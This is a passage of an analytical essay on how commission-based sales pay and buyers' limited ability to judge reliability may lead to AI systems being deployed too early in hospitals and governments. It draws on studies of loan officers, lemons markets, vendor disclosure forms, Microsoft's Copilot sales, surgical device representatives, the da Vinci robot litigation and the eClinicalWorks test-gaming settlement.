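Within a year, 5.2% of loans from officers paid for volume were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% of loans from officers on salary. After adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months, Agarwal and Ben-David estimated the increase at 1.2 percentage points, or about 28% of the salaried group's rate that year.

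The new loans looked as good as the old ones, judging by borrowers' credit scores and the bank's own formula for predicting defaults. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that officers had begun to ignore unfavourable "soft" information, which is what an officer learns from interviews and judgement that doesn't appear in a score. The formula also stopped working for unusually large loans, because the bank had built it using data from a period when officers rarely made them.

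An AI sale also involves hard and soft information. The hospital's purchasing department can collect the vendor's security certificates and test scores, and a salesperson on commission will readily supply them. The salesperson may also know that a similar hospital gave up on the system because its patients wrote in Spanish, but no form has a place for that. The bank's quality check didn't prevent the increase in defaults, so a vendor's internal approval process might not catch this kind of omission either.

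Approvals and loan sizes stayed high throughout the year, so the effect wasn't a brief reaction to a new scheme. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be bad, which suggests that haste contributed. Agarwal and Ben-David also cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper with loan officers at a commercial bank in India, in which rewards for volume again led to more approvals and worse loans.

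The loan officers, however, helped decide whether the bank should lend, while an account executive can only try to persuade the hospital to buy. If the hospital knows enough to refuse, the executive's lower standards matter much less. The banking evidence therefore applies most fully to buyers who rely on the vendor's advice.

Life insurance in India is nearer to that situation, because customers depend heavily on the agent. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that agents gave poor advice. When agents had to disclose the commission on one product, they recommended others with high commissions that didn't have to be disclosed. A survey of the agents found that their limited knowledge of the products also contributed to the bad advice. The same is likely in AI, where a salesperson may sincerely believe that a system is reliable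 because the demonstrations went well, and commission gives them little reason to find out more.

Payment for volume can also affect physical safety. Benson cites research on a bus company in Chile whose drivers had more accidents after it began paying them per passenger, and more than drivers at a competing company that paid no commission. Those drivers could be hurt in their own crashes, whereas a salesperson is in no physical danger when a hospital's software fails.

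### What holds sellers back

The bank's experiment also shows what can restrain a seller from making bad sales. The bank kept every one of these loans, so it bore the losses. Its risk managers reviewed the scheme monthly, and early in 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected and advised ending it. The bank put everyone back on salary. A vendor that depends on renewals has some of the same motives, since a disappointed hospital can cancel and warn other hospitals. In the cut-off rule, fear of losing future business raises *ρ*, and a large enough *ρ* will make a salesperson cautious whatever the commission.

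But this restraint applies more to the vendor than to its staff. Annual staff turnover was 47% in Benson's data, so the person who sold the hospital its system could easily have left before the contract came up for renewal. The bank also had an unusually clear signal, because a missed payment appears in its records within months. A misfiled emergency may appear only in a patient's notes, if anyone connects what happened to the patient with the misfiling.

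Consumption-based pay partly aligns the salesperson's interest with the vendor's. If a salesperson earns $15,000 when a hospital signs and another $35,000 if it keeps using the system, the expected commission is $46,500 from a hospital with a 90% chance of staying and $32,500 from one with a 50% chance. A busy salesperson would call the hospital more likely to stay first. But a salesperson with time to spare would still profit from selling to both, and a hospital that hasn't noticed the system's errors will keep using it, which still earns the salesperson commission.

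Commission also has benefits for customers. A hospital that would gain from a good system may never hear of it unless a salesperson has a reason to call. The drug company's 24% rise in productivity may have included many useful sales. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) argue in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* that commissions can usefully make advisers respond to supply conditions, such as which product costs less to provide. A cautious salesperson would also have turned away some buyers who would have done well.

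For every 100 loans that the bank's officers would have made on salary, they made about 131 when paid for volume. If the original 100 defaulted at the old rate, then roughly 8 or 9% of the additional 31 defaulted within a year, about twice the usual share. This estimate probably overstates the risk of lending to the additional borrowers, because larger loans to the original borrowers also caused some of the defaults. So at least nine in ten of the additional borrowers, whom the bank would have refused under the old plan, avoided default that year. A lender might accept those odds if it charged enough interest, but a hospital choosing a system to sort emergency messages should not, because the failures would harm the patients whose messages it missed.

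## Whether buyers can judge reliability before they sign

Premise 2 of the argument about sales pay is that buyers often can't find out how reliable a system is before they sign. If the hospital could find out how often the system misfiles an emergency, it would matter much less that the account executive has no reason to mention it. Economists have a standard theory of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

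### The market for lemons

George Akerlof set out the theory in 1970 using used cars, some of which are "lemons", American slang for cars that turn out to be bad. The theory applies easily to AI. Suppose half of the message-sorting systems on sale are good and half are lemons. A good system is worth $500,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $400,000 to supply, partly because careful testing is expensive. A lemon is worth $100,000 and costs $50,000. All the vendors make the same claims, so a hospital that can't tell the systems apart will pay at most the average value, $300,000. Vendors of good systems can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and hospitals that realise this will pay only $100,000 for what remains. A hospital and a good vendor would both have gained from a sale at $450,000, but that sale never happens.

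If *λ* is the share of lemons, the most a hospital will pay is

(1 − *λ*) × $500,000 + *λ* × $100,000,

which covers a good vendor's costs only while *λ* is 25% or less. If some good vendors have higher costs than others, those vendors leave first, which raises *λ*, lowers the price and drives out the next ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, describe this as the market's "death spiral".

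The theory only partly supports premise 2. Akerlof's buyers know how common lemons are, so they don't overpay on average, but they buy too few good products. Premature deployment is closer to the opposite mistake, buying too many bad ones. Hospitals that make this mistake must either underestimate the share of lemons or care less about a bad purchase than their patients would, because the patients bear most of the harm.

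A driver usually discovers a lemon within months, when it breaks down. Economists call a product an experience good if the buyer can judge it only by using it. Reputations and guarantees, among other things, help protect buyers of these goods. A product is a credence good if the buyer can't judge it even after using it. The message-sorting system is partly a credence good, because the hospital may never see the emergencies the system misfiles. Even if the vendor offers ten satisfied customers as references, all ten may be hospitals that haven't noticed these errors.

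Guarantees also stop being good evidence of safety when buyers rarely discover that a system is unsafe. Suppose a vendor promises to refund $500,000 if its system proves unsafe. If hospitals discover nine in ten unsafe systems, the promise costs the vendor of an unsafe system an average of $450,000 a sale. Only vendors of safe systems can afford that, so hospitals can rely on the promise. If hospitals discover only one in ten, the average cost falls to $50,000, which any vendor can afford, so hospitals can no longer rely on it.

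### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested the buyers' half of the theory on 330 people recruited online. Each participant answered 30 yes-or-no questions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each question, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and nobody told the participants how many.

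Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to answer about 55% of the questions correctly on their own. The first two rows below follow from the study's design, and the third combines the groups with and without scores.

| | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
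|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from a system chosen at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Correct answers from a system with a high score | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions that participants handed to AI | 60% | 48% | 33% |

Participants trusted AI too much in the market that resembles premature deployment, where nine systems in ten were lemons. They handed over a third of their decisions, when a typical participant should have handed over none, with or without the scores. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it in the other two markets, and 30 rounds of practice barely improved their guesses.

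Seeing the scores didn't change how often participants used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. In the market with three lemons, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins per task, equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. The gain was about 0.8 of an answer with six lemons and too small to distinguish from chance with nine.

The score is much like a benchmark result in a vendor's brochure. A system with a high score is good 88% of the time if three in ten systems are lemons, but only 25% of the time if nine in ten are. A hospital that sees a high score also needs to know how many bad products have similar scores, which it can't learn from the brochure.

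A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system, but also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one every time. Yet they used it for only 58% of their decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have. So buyers can err by trusting AI too little as well as too much, and some turn down a system that would plainly do better than they do.

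The experiment made lemons unusually easy to detect. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right, nobody was trying to sell them anything, and the lemons were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than a coin toss. A bad commercial product is more likely to be one that is right 80% of the time when the job needs 99%. On the other hand, the participants were amateurs playing for cents, and they faced ten new systems in every round, whereas a hospital can spend months on one system and ask its own doctors. But expertise helps only up to a point. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which endoscopists combined AI advice sensibly with their own judgement, and another in which radiologists did so only when the AI's advice was certain.

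### What vendors tell local governments

In theory, vendors of good systems can escape the lemons problem by publishing their test results. The best vendor publishes first, and the second best follows so that buyers don't group it with the rest. Each remaining vendor has the same reason to publish, until buyers assume that any vendor that hasn't done so has bad results. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers often withhold results, bury bad ones or make them hard to follow.

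Local governments in the United States have come close to testing this. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps the answers in a searchable registry. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

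The 39 vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 earned the top score on that. But 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. The results the others gave were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the questions were or who marked the answers. None had tested on publicly available data, so an official couldn't compare two products or repeat a test. On training data, 22 vendors got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

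Many of the answers were closer to advertising. Vendors wrote that their products would "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless" support. Asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. In interviews, vendors were open about using the form for marketing. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, which makes sense if customers first come across products in the registry. Some officials also wanted this kind of information. A finance specialist from a small city wanted to know only how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked.

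The vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. Most of what they send to a government can become public under freedom of information laws, so a competitor may read it. One vendor would not describe its methods, saying "that's our edge". Small firms worried about legal risk and had no lawyers to advise them. Many had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and had no information about its training data. Some added that results depend on how the customer uses the product.

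These are fair reasons for not describing training data or prompts, but weaker reasons for not giving an error rate. A vendor can report that its product misread 4% of permit applications in a test without revealing how the product works, and it can run that test even if another company built the underlying model. A more likely explanation is that an honest 4% looks bad beside a competitor's "high accuracy". More than half of vendors give no results and still appear in the registry, so leaving them out does vendors little harm. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, and both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies often rely instead on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a company's security controls and does not measure how often its AI is wrong.

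The study covers what vendors were willing to make public early on, and some would surely share more in a private meeting. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are most useful in those meetings. They advise the coalition not to certify quality on the forms alone, but they found that a vague answer can give an official something to ask about. For example, if a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", as one did, the official can ask who does the reviewing and what it involves. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out.

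That seems right, but how much the conversation reveals depends on the official's questions. Salespeople also work hard to build friendly relationships, so an official may trust a vendor that hasn't disclosed what matters. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding independent audits, trials and ways for governments to tell each other how past purchases turned out. Sharing this information would be cheap, and it would give a small city some of what the vendor's salesperson already knows about other customers.

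### Demonstrations, benchmarks and pilots

Buyers also watch the product work, which feels like much better evidence than a form. Suppose a system sorts 80% of messages correctly. If the hospital picks ten at random for a demonstration, the system will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. If the vendor's solutions engineer tries messages the night before and keeps ten that worked, the system will get all ten right every time. The engineer may think of this as ordinary preparation, since a demonstration is meant to show the product working. The hospital can avoid the problem by bringing its own messages and not sending them in advance.

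Benchmarks use many more examples, but the vendor usually chooses which results to publish. A product tested at ten hospitals will have done better at some than at others, and the brochure will probably feature the best result. Even the average across all ten may not predict how well the product will do at an eleventh.

A pilot on the hospital's own work avoids some of these problems, but a short one includes too few of the cases that matter. At five emergency messages a week, a six-week pilot includes 30. A system that misses one emergency in 20 has a 21% chance of missing none of those 30. After a perfect pilot, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the system misses fewer than about one in ten. If its nurses overlook one in 20, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the system was better or worse than they are. These figures also depend on somebody noticing any miss that occurs.

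The vendor also influences the conditions of the trial. It may suggest starting with the most enthusiastic department and send its best engineers to fix problems by hand, which nobody will do after the rollout. If the hospital's executives have already committed to the project, as OpenAI's Maggie Hott prefers, the staff who run the trial know which result the executives want. An open-ended trial also gives a mediocre system more chances to pass. If the system has a 30% chance of meeting its targets in any given month, and the vendor can ask for another month after each failure, it has a 66% chance of passing within three months.

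A good pilot is still worth running, because it can reveal things that a test on old messages can't. It can show whether nurses follow the system's advice too readily or learn to ignore it, whether the connection to patients' records fails on a busy Monday, and whether the system still saves the promised time once somebody has to check its output. The hospital should choose the departments itself, including a difficult one, and run at least part of the pilot without the vendor's engineers. It should set the end date and the grounds for rejection before the pilot starts, and it can write them into the terms of purchase.

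The hospital would also find missed emergencies much faster by starting from emergency department visits, as in the test on old messages, than by rereading a random sample of routine messages. If the system overlooks one emergency in ten, it will file about one as routine every two weeks. A nurse who rereads a random tenth of the routine messages would find one about every 20 weeks, long after the pilot had ended.

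### Buyers who resist

Some evidence suggests that buyers are harder to persuade than premise 2 implies. The best-known case is Microsoft's reported cut in 2025 to its salespeople's growth targets for products including Foundry, which customers use to build AI agents. In December, Holmes reported in The Information that several divisions had made cuts after many salespeople missed their targets in the year to June. According to that story, as relayed in TechRadar's *Microsoft denies reports of lower AI sales targets*, fewer than one in five salespeople in one US sales unit of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had reached a target of 50% growth in Foundry sales. Microsoft cut that target to 25% in July 2025, according to The Verge's *Microsoft reportedly takes its AI sales targets down a notch*. Another group's target reportedly fell from doubling its sales to 50% growth.

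A Microsoft spokesperson told TechRadar that The Information had confused growth with sales quotas, and that "aggregate sales quotas for AI products have not been lowered". TechRadar pointed out that this didn't deny a cut in growth targets, though according to The Verge's summary of a statement to CNBC, Microsoft denied lowering either quotas or growth targets. The report and the statement to TechRadar can both be true, because the aggregate doesn't change if Microsoft lowers one unit's target for Foundry and raises another target by the same amount.

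A salesperson whose Foundry sales grew by 40% would also have missed the target of 50% growth, despite selling much more than before. The figures don't show why customers held back. Price or a lack of obvious uses could explain it as much as doubts about reliability.

In one case, the investment firm Carlyle cut its spending on Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, because it failed to pull data reliably from other applications, according to the news site Parameter. Carlyle found this out by using the product. The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* describes customers who complained in the summer of 2025 that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. They too found the faults through use. Both cases show buyers judging an experience good after they had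 bought it, so neither is evidence that customers can spot faults before signing. The cases do suggest that customers notice visible faults and act on them, which limits how long a vendor can profit from such faults.

Many customers also declined to buy. In January 2026 Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3% (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). This is strong evidence that even a powerful vendor can't sell AI to just anybody. By October Microsoft's Satya Nadella was telling analysts that customers had become less interested in the latest "shiny object" and more interested in cost, reliability and security (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Nadella has an interest in saying this, since Microsoft sells itself as the dependable choice, but his account fits the rise in compliance checks that Amble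 and da Costa found.

The buyers best able to refuse have technical staff, a working alternative and a task in which errors are obvious. Carlyle had at least the last, because missing data is easy to see. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed officials from places with populations of about 20,000 to more than five million, and a city of 20,000 is unlikely to employ anyone who can test a model. Refusing can also take some effort. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 1 December 2026 for Copilot licences aimed at small and midsize businesses, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. A business that doesn't want it has to have the limit set to zero.

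### What a missed target does to the pressure to sell

Lowering a sales target can increase or reduce the pressure on a salesperson, depending on how much they have already sold. Imagine a salesperson who sold $2 million of Foundry last year and has sold $2.4 million this year with a month to go. Under a 50% growth target they need $3 million, which is out of reach, so they may as well let customers take their time. Under a 25% target they need $2.5 million, so they have a reason to hurry a customer into one more $100,000 deal. A colleague who had already sold $2.6 million would feel less pressure under the lower target.

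The reports from 2026 cover Copilot but not what happened to Foundry's targets. They show Microsoft responding to disappointment by selling harder. It had been trying to sell Copilot seats while getting everyone else to use a free version, but it changed that strategy after feedback from financial analysts, according to MSNBC's *Microsoft executive touts Copilot sales traction as AI anxiety weighs on stock*. Judson Althoff, the head of its commercial business, told staff that the company had set "some pretty big audacious goals" for Copilot sales in the first quarter of 2026 and essentially hit them, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft hits ‘audacious’ Copilot targets after pivot to paid AI strategy*. Paid seats rose from 15 million to 20 million by April, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), the research firm that publishes Foley's work. In February, Microsoft promoted four sales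 leaders to executive vice president. The analyst Ken Dulaney argued in *Microsoft Sales Push Ignores Copilot issues* that a sales-led push would not solve the product's usability problems.

Dulaney's criticism was only partly fair, because Microsoft was working on the product too. *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that after the complaints of summer 2025, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for models that would improve Copilot, a suggestion he described as "heresy" at the time. In October 2026 Nadella reported that user satisfaction had risen by nearly 20% in a quarter to a record high. Resistance from customers therefore seems to have led Microsoft to improve the product as well as sell it harder, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the extra sales.

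Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, called selling AI to enterprises "a decadelong thing" and said the company would be patient. A start-up with nine months of cash left can't afford to be. If customers with technical staff have already tested its product and turned it down, its salespeople still have to meet their quota, mostly by selling to customers that can't test it.

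## What the selling of medical devices and software has shown

Premise 3 of the argument about sales pay is that systems enter high-stakes workflows too early. Companies have sold surgical devices and medical-record software to hospitals for decades, long enough for researchers to interview salespeople and for courts and prosecutors to examine what vendors did. These precedents support the premise only as far as the evidence connects what sellers were paid for, what they did and who was harmed. The evidence on pay and conduct is often good, but the connection to harm is usually an inference.

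### Commission by the operation

Companies that make artificial joints, plates and screws employ device representatives, salespeople who often stand in the operating room while surgeons use the products. *Salespeople in the Surgical Suite* (O'Connor, Pollner and Fugh-Berman, 2016) draws on interviews with one current and two former representatives, 15 surgeons and a medical assistant. The representative makes sure that all the parts have arrived and uses a laser pointer to show staff which one the surgeon needs next. This help is useful because a knee replacement typically involves eight trays, each holding 30 to 60 pieces of metal.

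One former sales representative had no salary and earned 12.5% of everything he sold. He was always happy to attend an external fixation, an operation in which a metal frame outside the body is used to hold a broken bone in place. The products for each operation averaged about $5,000, so he earned about $600 for an hour's work. In some months he sold $40,000 to $50,000 worth of these frames and earned roughly $5,000 to $6,000 in commission. When a sale was too small to cover his time and travel, he might suggest to the surgeon that no representative needed to attend. The help a surgeon got therefore depended partly on the price of the parts.

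The same man complained that surgeons had got used to plates costing $2,000 or more when a $300 plate would do for most fractures. At a 12.5% commission, the cheap plate would have earned him $37.50 and the expensive one at least $250. He mostly blamed the surgeons, who weren't paying the bill, but he thought they also felt obliged to choose the expensive device because they knew the representative was trying to earn a living.

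The other former representative had learned to tell surgeons that a ceramic part, which cost three times as much as the alternative, should last longer in a young patient. He didn't know whether this was true. He said he had never sold anything he knew to be inferior, but had often thought, "I don't think this is any better, but I know it's more expensive." His company also made an implant with a 99% survival rate at 15 years but told representatives never to market it. They supplied it only if a doctor asked for it by name.

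That implant matters for premise 3 because only an old product can have a 15-year record. If new products cost more, a percentage commission pays salespeople more for selling the products with the least evidence behind them, even if nobody at the company intends this.

Three representatives are a small sample, and both critics had left for medical school. The one still in the job said that his presence got patients off the operating table sooner, which reduced infections and gave him time for another sale. O'Connor and colleagues cite a study of a heart clinic in which doctors used more of a company's stents when its representatives were present, and costs rose. But doctors who already preferred those stents may have been more likely to invite the representatives, and higher costs don't show that patients were injured.

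Doctors report that sales representatives have a modest influence on them. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and cancer specialists. A third said that sales representatives had no influence on whether they used a new drug or device, 41% said a little and 23% said somewhat. The true influence is probably larger, because the doctors seem to have described themselves generously. Of those asked about their own habits, 53% said they usually told patients if a product had received expedited approval, while 41% of those asked about the average doctor in their specialty said that doctor usually did.

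Many surgeons think that representatives make operations safer. Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues (2017), in *We can't get along without each other*, interviewed 22 Canadian physicians who implant heart and orthopaedic devices, and most depended on representatives. One said that a representative who helped the nurses with unfamiliar instruments made surgery "quicker and safer". Another described replacing a worn-out artificial knee with a system whose parts came in 13 trays and fitted together in about 300 ways. During such an operation, a representative could prevent a serious mistake by pointing out that a part belongs to the next size up.

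Other physicians had learned to be wary. Representatives varied in how openly they discussed defects, and one heart specialist stopped using a manufacturer's products because it had learned of a problem with a type of wire and left it on the shelves. Only 22 of the 561 physicians invited took part, so they may not be typical. The interviews cannot show whether patients do better when a representative is in the room.

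*Multiple constraints compromise decision-making about implantable medical devices for individual patients* (Gagliardi, Ducey and colleagues, 2017), a second paper from the same interviews, described what looks very much like premature deployment. One surgeon called orthopaedics "one big running beta test" and gave the example of the locking plate, whose screws fix into the plate itself. Surgeons began using these plates everywhere and took three to five years to work out how the plates failed and when to avoid them.

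The best-known failure of this kind involved certain metal-on-metal artificial hips. According to O'Connor and colleagues, surgeons had implanted 500,000 before the hips came off the market, and some patients suffered chronic pain and needed another operation. The manufacturers hadn't had to test the hips in patients, because American regulators clear many devices as substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. O'Connor and colleagues blame the lack of proof, aggressive marketing and surgeons' readiness to adopt new products, but they don't separate the effects of the three. Sales representatives may have sped up the hips' adoption, but without a trial, even a representative on a flat salary couldn't have warned anyone.

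### The da Vinci robot

Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system is the best-documented case of salespeople being paid according to how much a hospital uses a product. The surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments that enter the patient through small cuts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the system for some operations in 2000 and for removing the prostate in 2001. Intuitive said that 1,371 American hospitals had bought one by early 2013.

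In March of that year the New York Times published an article by Rabin, syndicated as *Salesmen in the surgical suite*, based partly on internal company emails. One sales team's pay depended on a quarterly quota of operations performed with the robot, a form of consumption-based pay.

Some of the emails were about timing. On Monday 28 June 2010, a clinical sales director told the team to "scrub" surgeons' schedules for Thursday and Friday operations that could be moved earlier. A new quarter began that Thursday. Larkin found software salespeople timing contracts in much the same way. Having the same operation two days early probably does a patient little harm.

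In other emails, the company urged staff to get surgeons to switch patients to robotic operations. In August 2010 another director told a team to challenge trained surgeons whenever the team saw an open or conventional keyhole operation, and to be dissatisfied with any day that ended "without a converted case". In 2011 a representative reported that a gynaecological surgeon in Utah, who had stopped using the robot, had agreed to convert the next two operations.

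The emails about supervision are the most relevant to premature use. Before a hospital lets a surgeon use the robot alone, it usually requires the surgeon to perform some operations supervised by a more experienced surgeon, called a proctor. In December 2009 a sales representative told a hospital in Billings that its requirement of five supervised operations was "on the high side" and could have "unintended consequences". The hospital replied that it would probably reduce the number to three. In May 2011 a regional sales manager noted that surgeons in one area had used the robot only five times, against a goal of 36 operations by the end of June. The manager told staff not to let proctoring or credentialing, the hospital's approval of a surgeon, get in the way.

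Intuitive's spokeswoman told Rabin that hospitals decide who is qualified and that "we do not make recommendations". That statement is hard to reconcile with the Billings email. The company also said that studies showed better results from robotic than from open surgery. Some of its representatives testified that surgeons needed to use the robot often to keep up their skills.

The representatives had a point. Experts testified in a later trial that surgeons didn't become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 operations. A surgeon who did three a month would take more than four years to reach 150. More operations per surgeon would have shortened that period, so a quota could in principle have made patients safer. This is a reason for a hospital to give all its robotic operations to one or two surgeons, but it doesn't justify letting surgeons work alone after fewer supervised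 operations.

Intuitive had also shortened its own training. When the FDA asked how surgeons would learn to use the robot, the company described a 70-item exam and three days of hands-on training. By 2002 it had replaced them with a ten-question online quiz and one day of training. The FDA told Rabin that it can't make training a condition of clearing a device in this way.

Lawyers suing Intuitive supplied the emails and had an incentive to choose the most damaging ones, so the emails can't show how common such pressure was. They do show that managers as well as junior staff applied it, and that at least one hospital was ready to relax its rules after hearing from a salesperson.

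### Fred Taylor's operation

The lawyers represented the family of Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. In September 2008 the urologist Scott Bildsten operated on Taylor with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first robotic operation without a proctor.

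In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, Justice Owens (2017) set out the facts for the majority of the state's Supreme Court. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It also told them to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more and patients who had already had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three such operations, and because of his weight Bildsten didn't put him in the recommended position.

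During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in Taylor's rectum, switched to open surgery and called in another surgeon to repair it. According to Rabin, the operation should have taken five hours but lasted more than 13. Taylor was left incontinent, with a colostomy bag, and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

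Taylor had sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All but Intuitive settled before trial. The trial judge dismissed most of the claims against Intuitive, including those under warranty and consumer protection law, and left the jury to decide only whether its warnings had been adequate. Bildsten had said in a deposition that nobody warned him against operating on a man of Taylor's size. But Intuitive had given surgeons a manual containing warnings, and a urologist called by the company testified that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing him.

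The family appealed, partly because the judge hadn't told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is in a better position to advise them. The company argued that warning Bildsten also met any duty to warn the hospital.

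Owens rejected this. Washington's product liability law requires a manufacturer to provide warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. A doctor is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient but is not responsible for passing warnings on to the hospital. The hospital also has its own duty to patients and decides which surgeons may use the robot, so it needs to know the risks. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

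In February 2017 the court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. The vote was six to three, according to the Associated Press (2017). The court also ruled that the new jury should judge the warnings under strict liability, which means deciding whether they were adequate regardless of how careful Intuitive had been. But the jury could still clear the company if it decided that Bildsten's negligence was the real cause.

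Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but thought that only the hospital could sue over a failure to warn. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, the defence lawyer Miller (2017) called the decision "a significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. Even the state's hospital association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals aren't best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. The association may also have recognised that hospitals would find it harder to justify ignoring a warning they had received.

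The majority was probably right that hospitals need to know about the warnings. Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised operations, the minimum that Intuitive set. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four. One or two more operations is a small increase compared with the 150 it takes to become confident. A rule that a surgeon's first unsupervised patients must be thin and have had no abdominal surgery would have protected Taylor more, but a hospital could write that rule only if it knew about the warnings.

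None of this shows that sales pay led to Taylor's injury. The emails Rabin quoted date from 2009 to 2011, after Taylor's operation, and those with a stated location concern other places. Owens didn't discuss quotas. The surgeon knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate" but went ahead anyway, for reasons that nobody has connected to a salesperson. There is evidence from Billings that a salesperson could weaken a hospital's safeguards, and Taylor's case illustrates what can happen when safeguards are weak, but the link between the two is an inference.

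### Was the robot itself any good?

Later trials had mixed results. In Australia, Yaxley and colleagues randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to robotic or open surgery and reported in 2016 that the two groups had similar urinary and sexual function after 12 weeks. A follow-up two years after surgery found the same. The men who had robotic surgery lost less blood and went home sooner. So for a patient with an experienced surgeon, the robot was a reasonable choice with some advantages, and Taylor's experience was not typical.

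The results for cervical cancer were different. In a trial that Ramirez and colleagues reported in 2018, 631 women with early disease had either open surgery or surgery through small cuts. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open-surgery group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 86% of the other group. Only about one in six of the operations through small cuts used a robot, so the trial provides little evidence about the robot in particular. But surgeons had been operating through small cuts for years before anyone ran a large randomised trial. A sales representative who persuaded a surgeon to switch from open surgery in 2010 could have sincerely believed that the change was better for the patient, and so could the surgeon.

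### A test with sixteen answers

Health-record software is closer to enterprise AI. In 2009 Congress set up a programme that paid American doctors and hospitals to adopt certified electronic-record software. To get certified, a vendor had to state that its product met the government's criteria and pass a test by an approved body. Uncertified software would have been very hard to sell.

eClinicalWorks was one of the largest vendors. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* describes how, in the government's account, it cheated on the test in 2017's most prominent case of this kind. The software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The test used only 16 codes, so the company typed those 16 into the program. The government also alleged that the software didn't always record orders for scans reliably or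 check whether a patient's drugs would interact, and that it kept an inaccurate log of what users had done. A judge's order in a later lawsuit, *Permenter et al v. eClinical Works LLC* (2022), lists other defects alleged in the original case, including failures to track patients' medications and laboratory results.

The trick with the codes is the same as training an AI model on the questions in a benchmark. A doctor who checked that the product was certified had done what the government recommended but still didn't know whether it could handle a code outside the sixteen tested. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, sued on the government's behalf, as American law allows whistleblowers to do, and received about $30 million of the settlement.

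The government was the main financial victim, because it had paid doctors for using software that didn't qualify. Thousands of them had claimed the money without knowing this, according to LexBlog. Patients were at risk if a doctor relied on the software to warn about two drugs and the warning was missing, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify anyone who was harmed. It also states that the claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined. The Justice Department filed its *United States' Complaint in Intervention* "for the limited purpose of settlement", so no court tested the evidence.

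The case also provides little evidence about sales pay. Three founders shared responsibility for almost all of the $155 million, a developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. None of the six had a sales job. The company presumably wanted a product it could sell, and it would have wanted that even if every salesperson had been on a fixed salary. The case is much better evidence for premise 2, because so many buyers, with a certificate in front of them, failed to see what was wrong.

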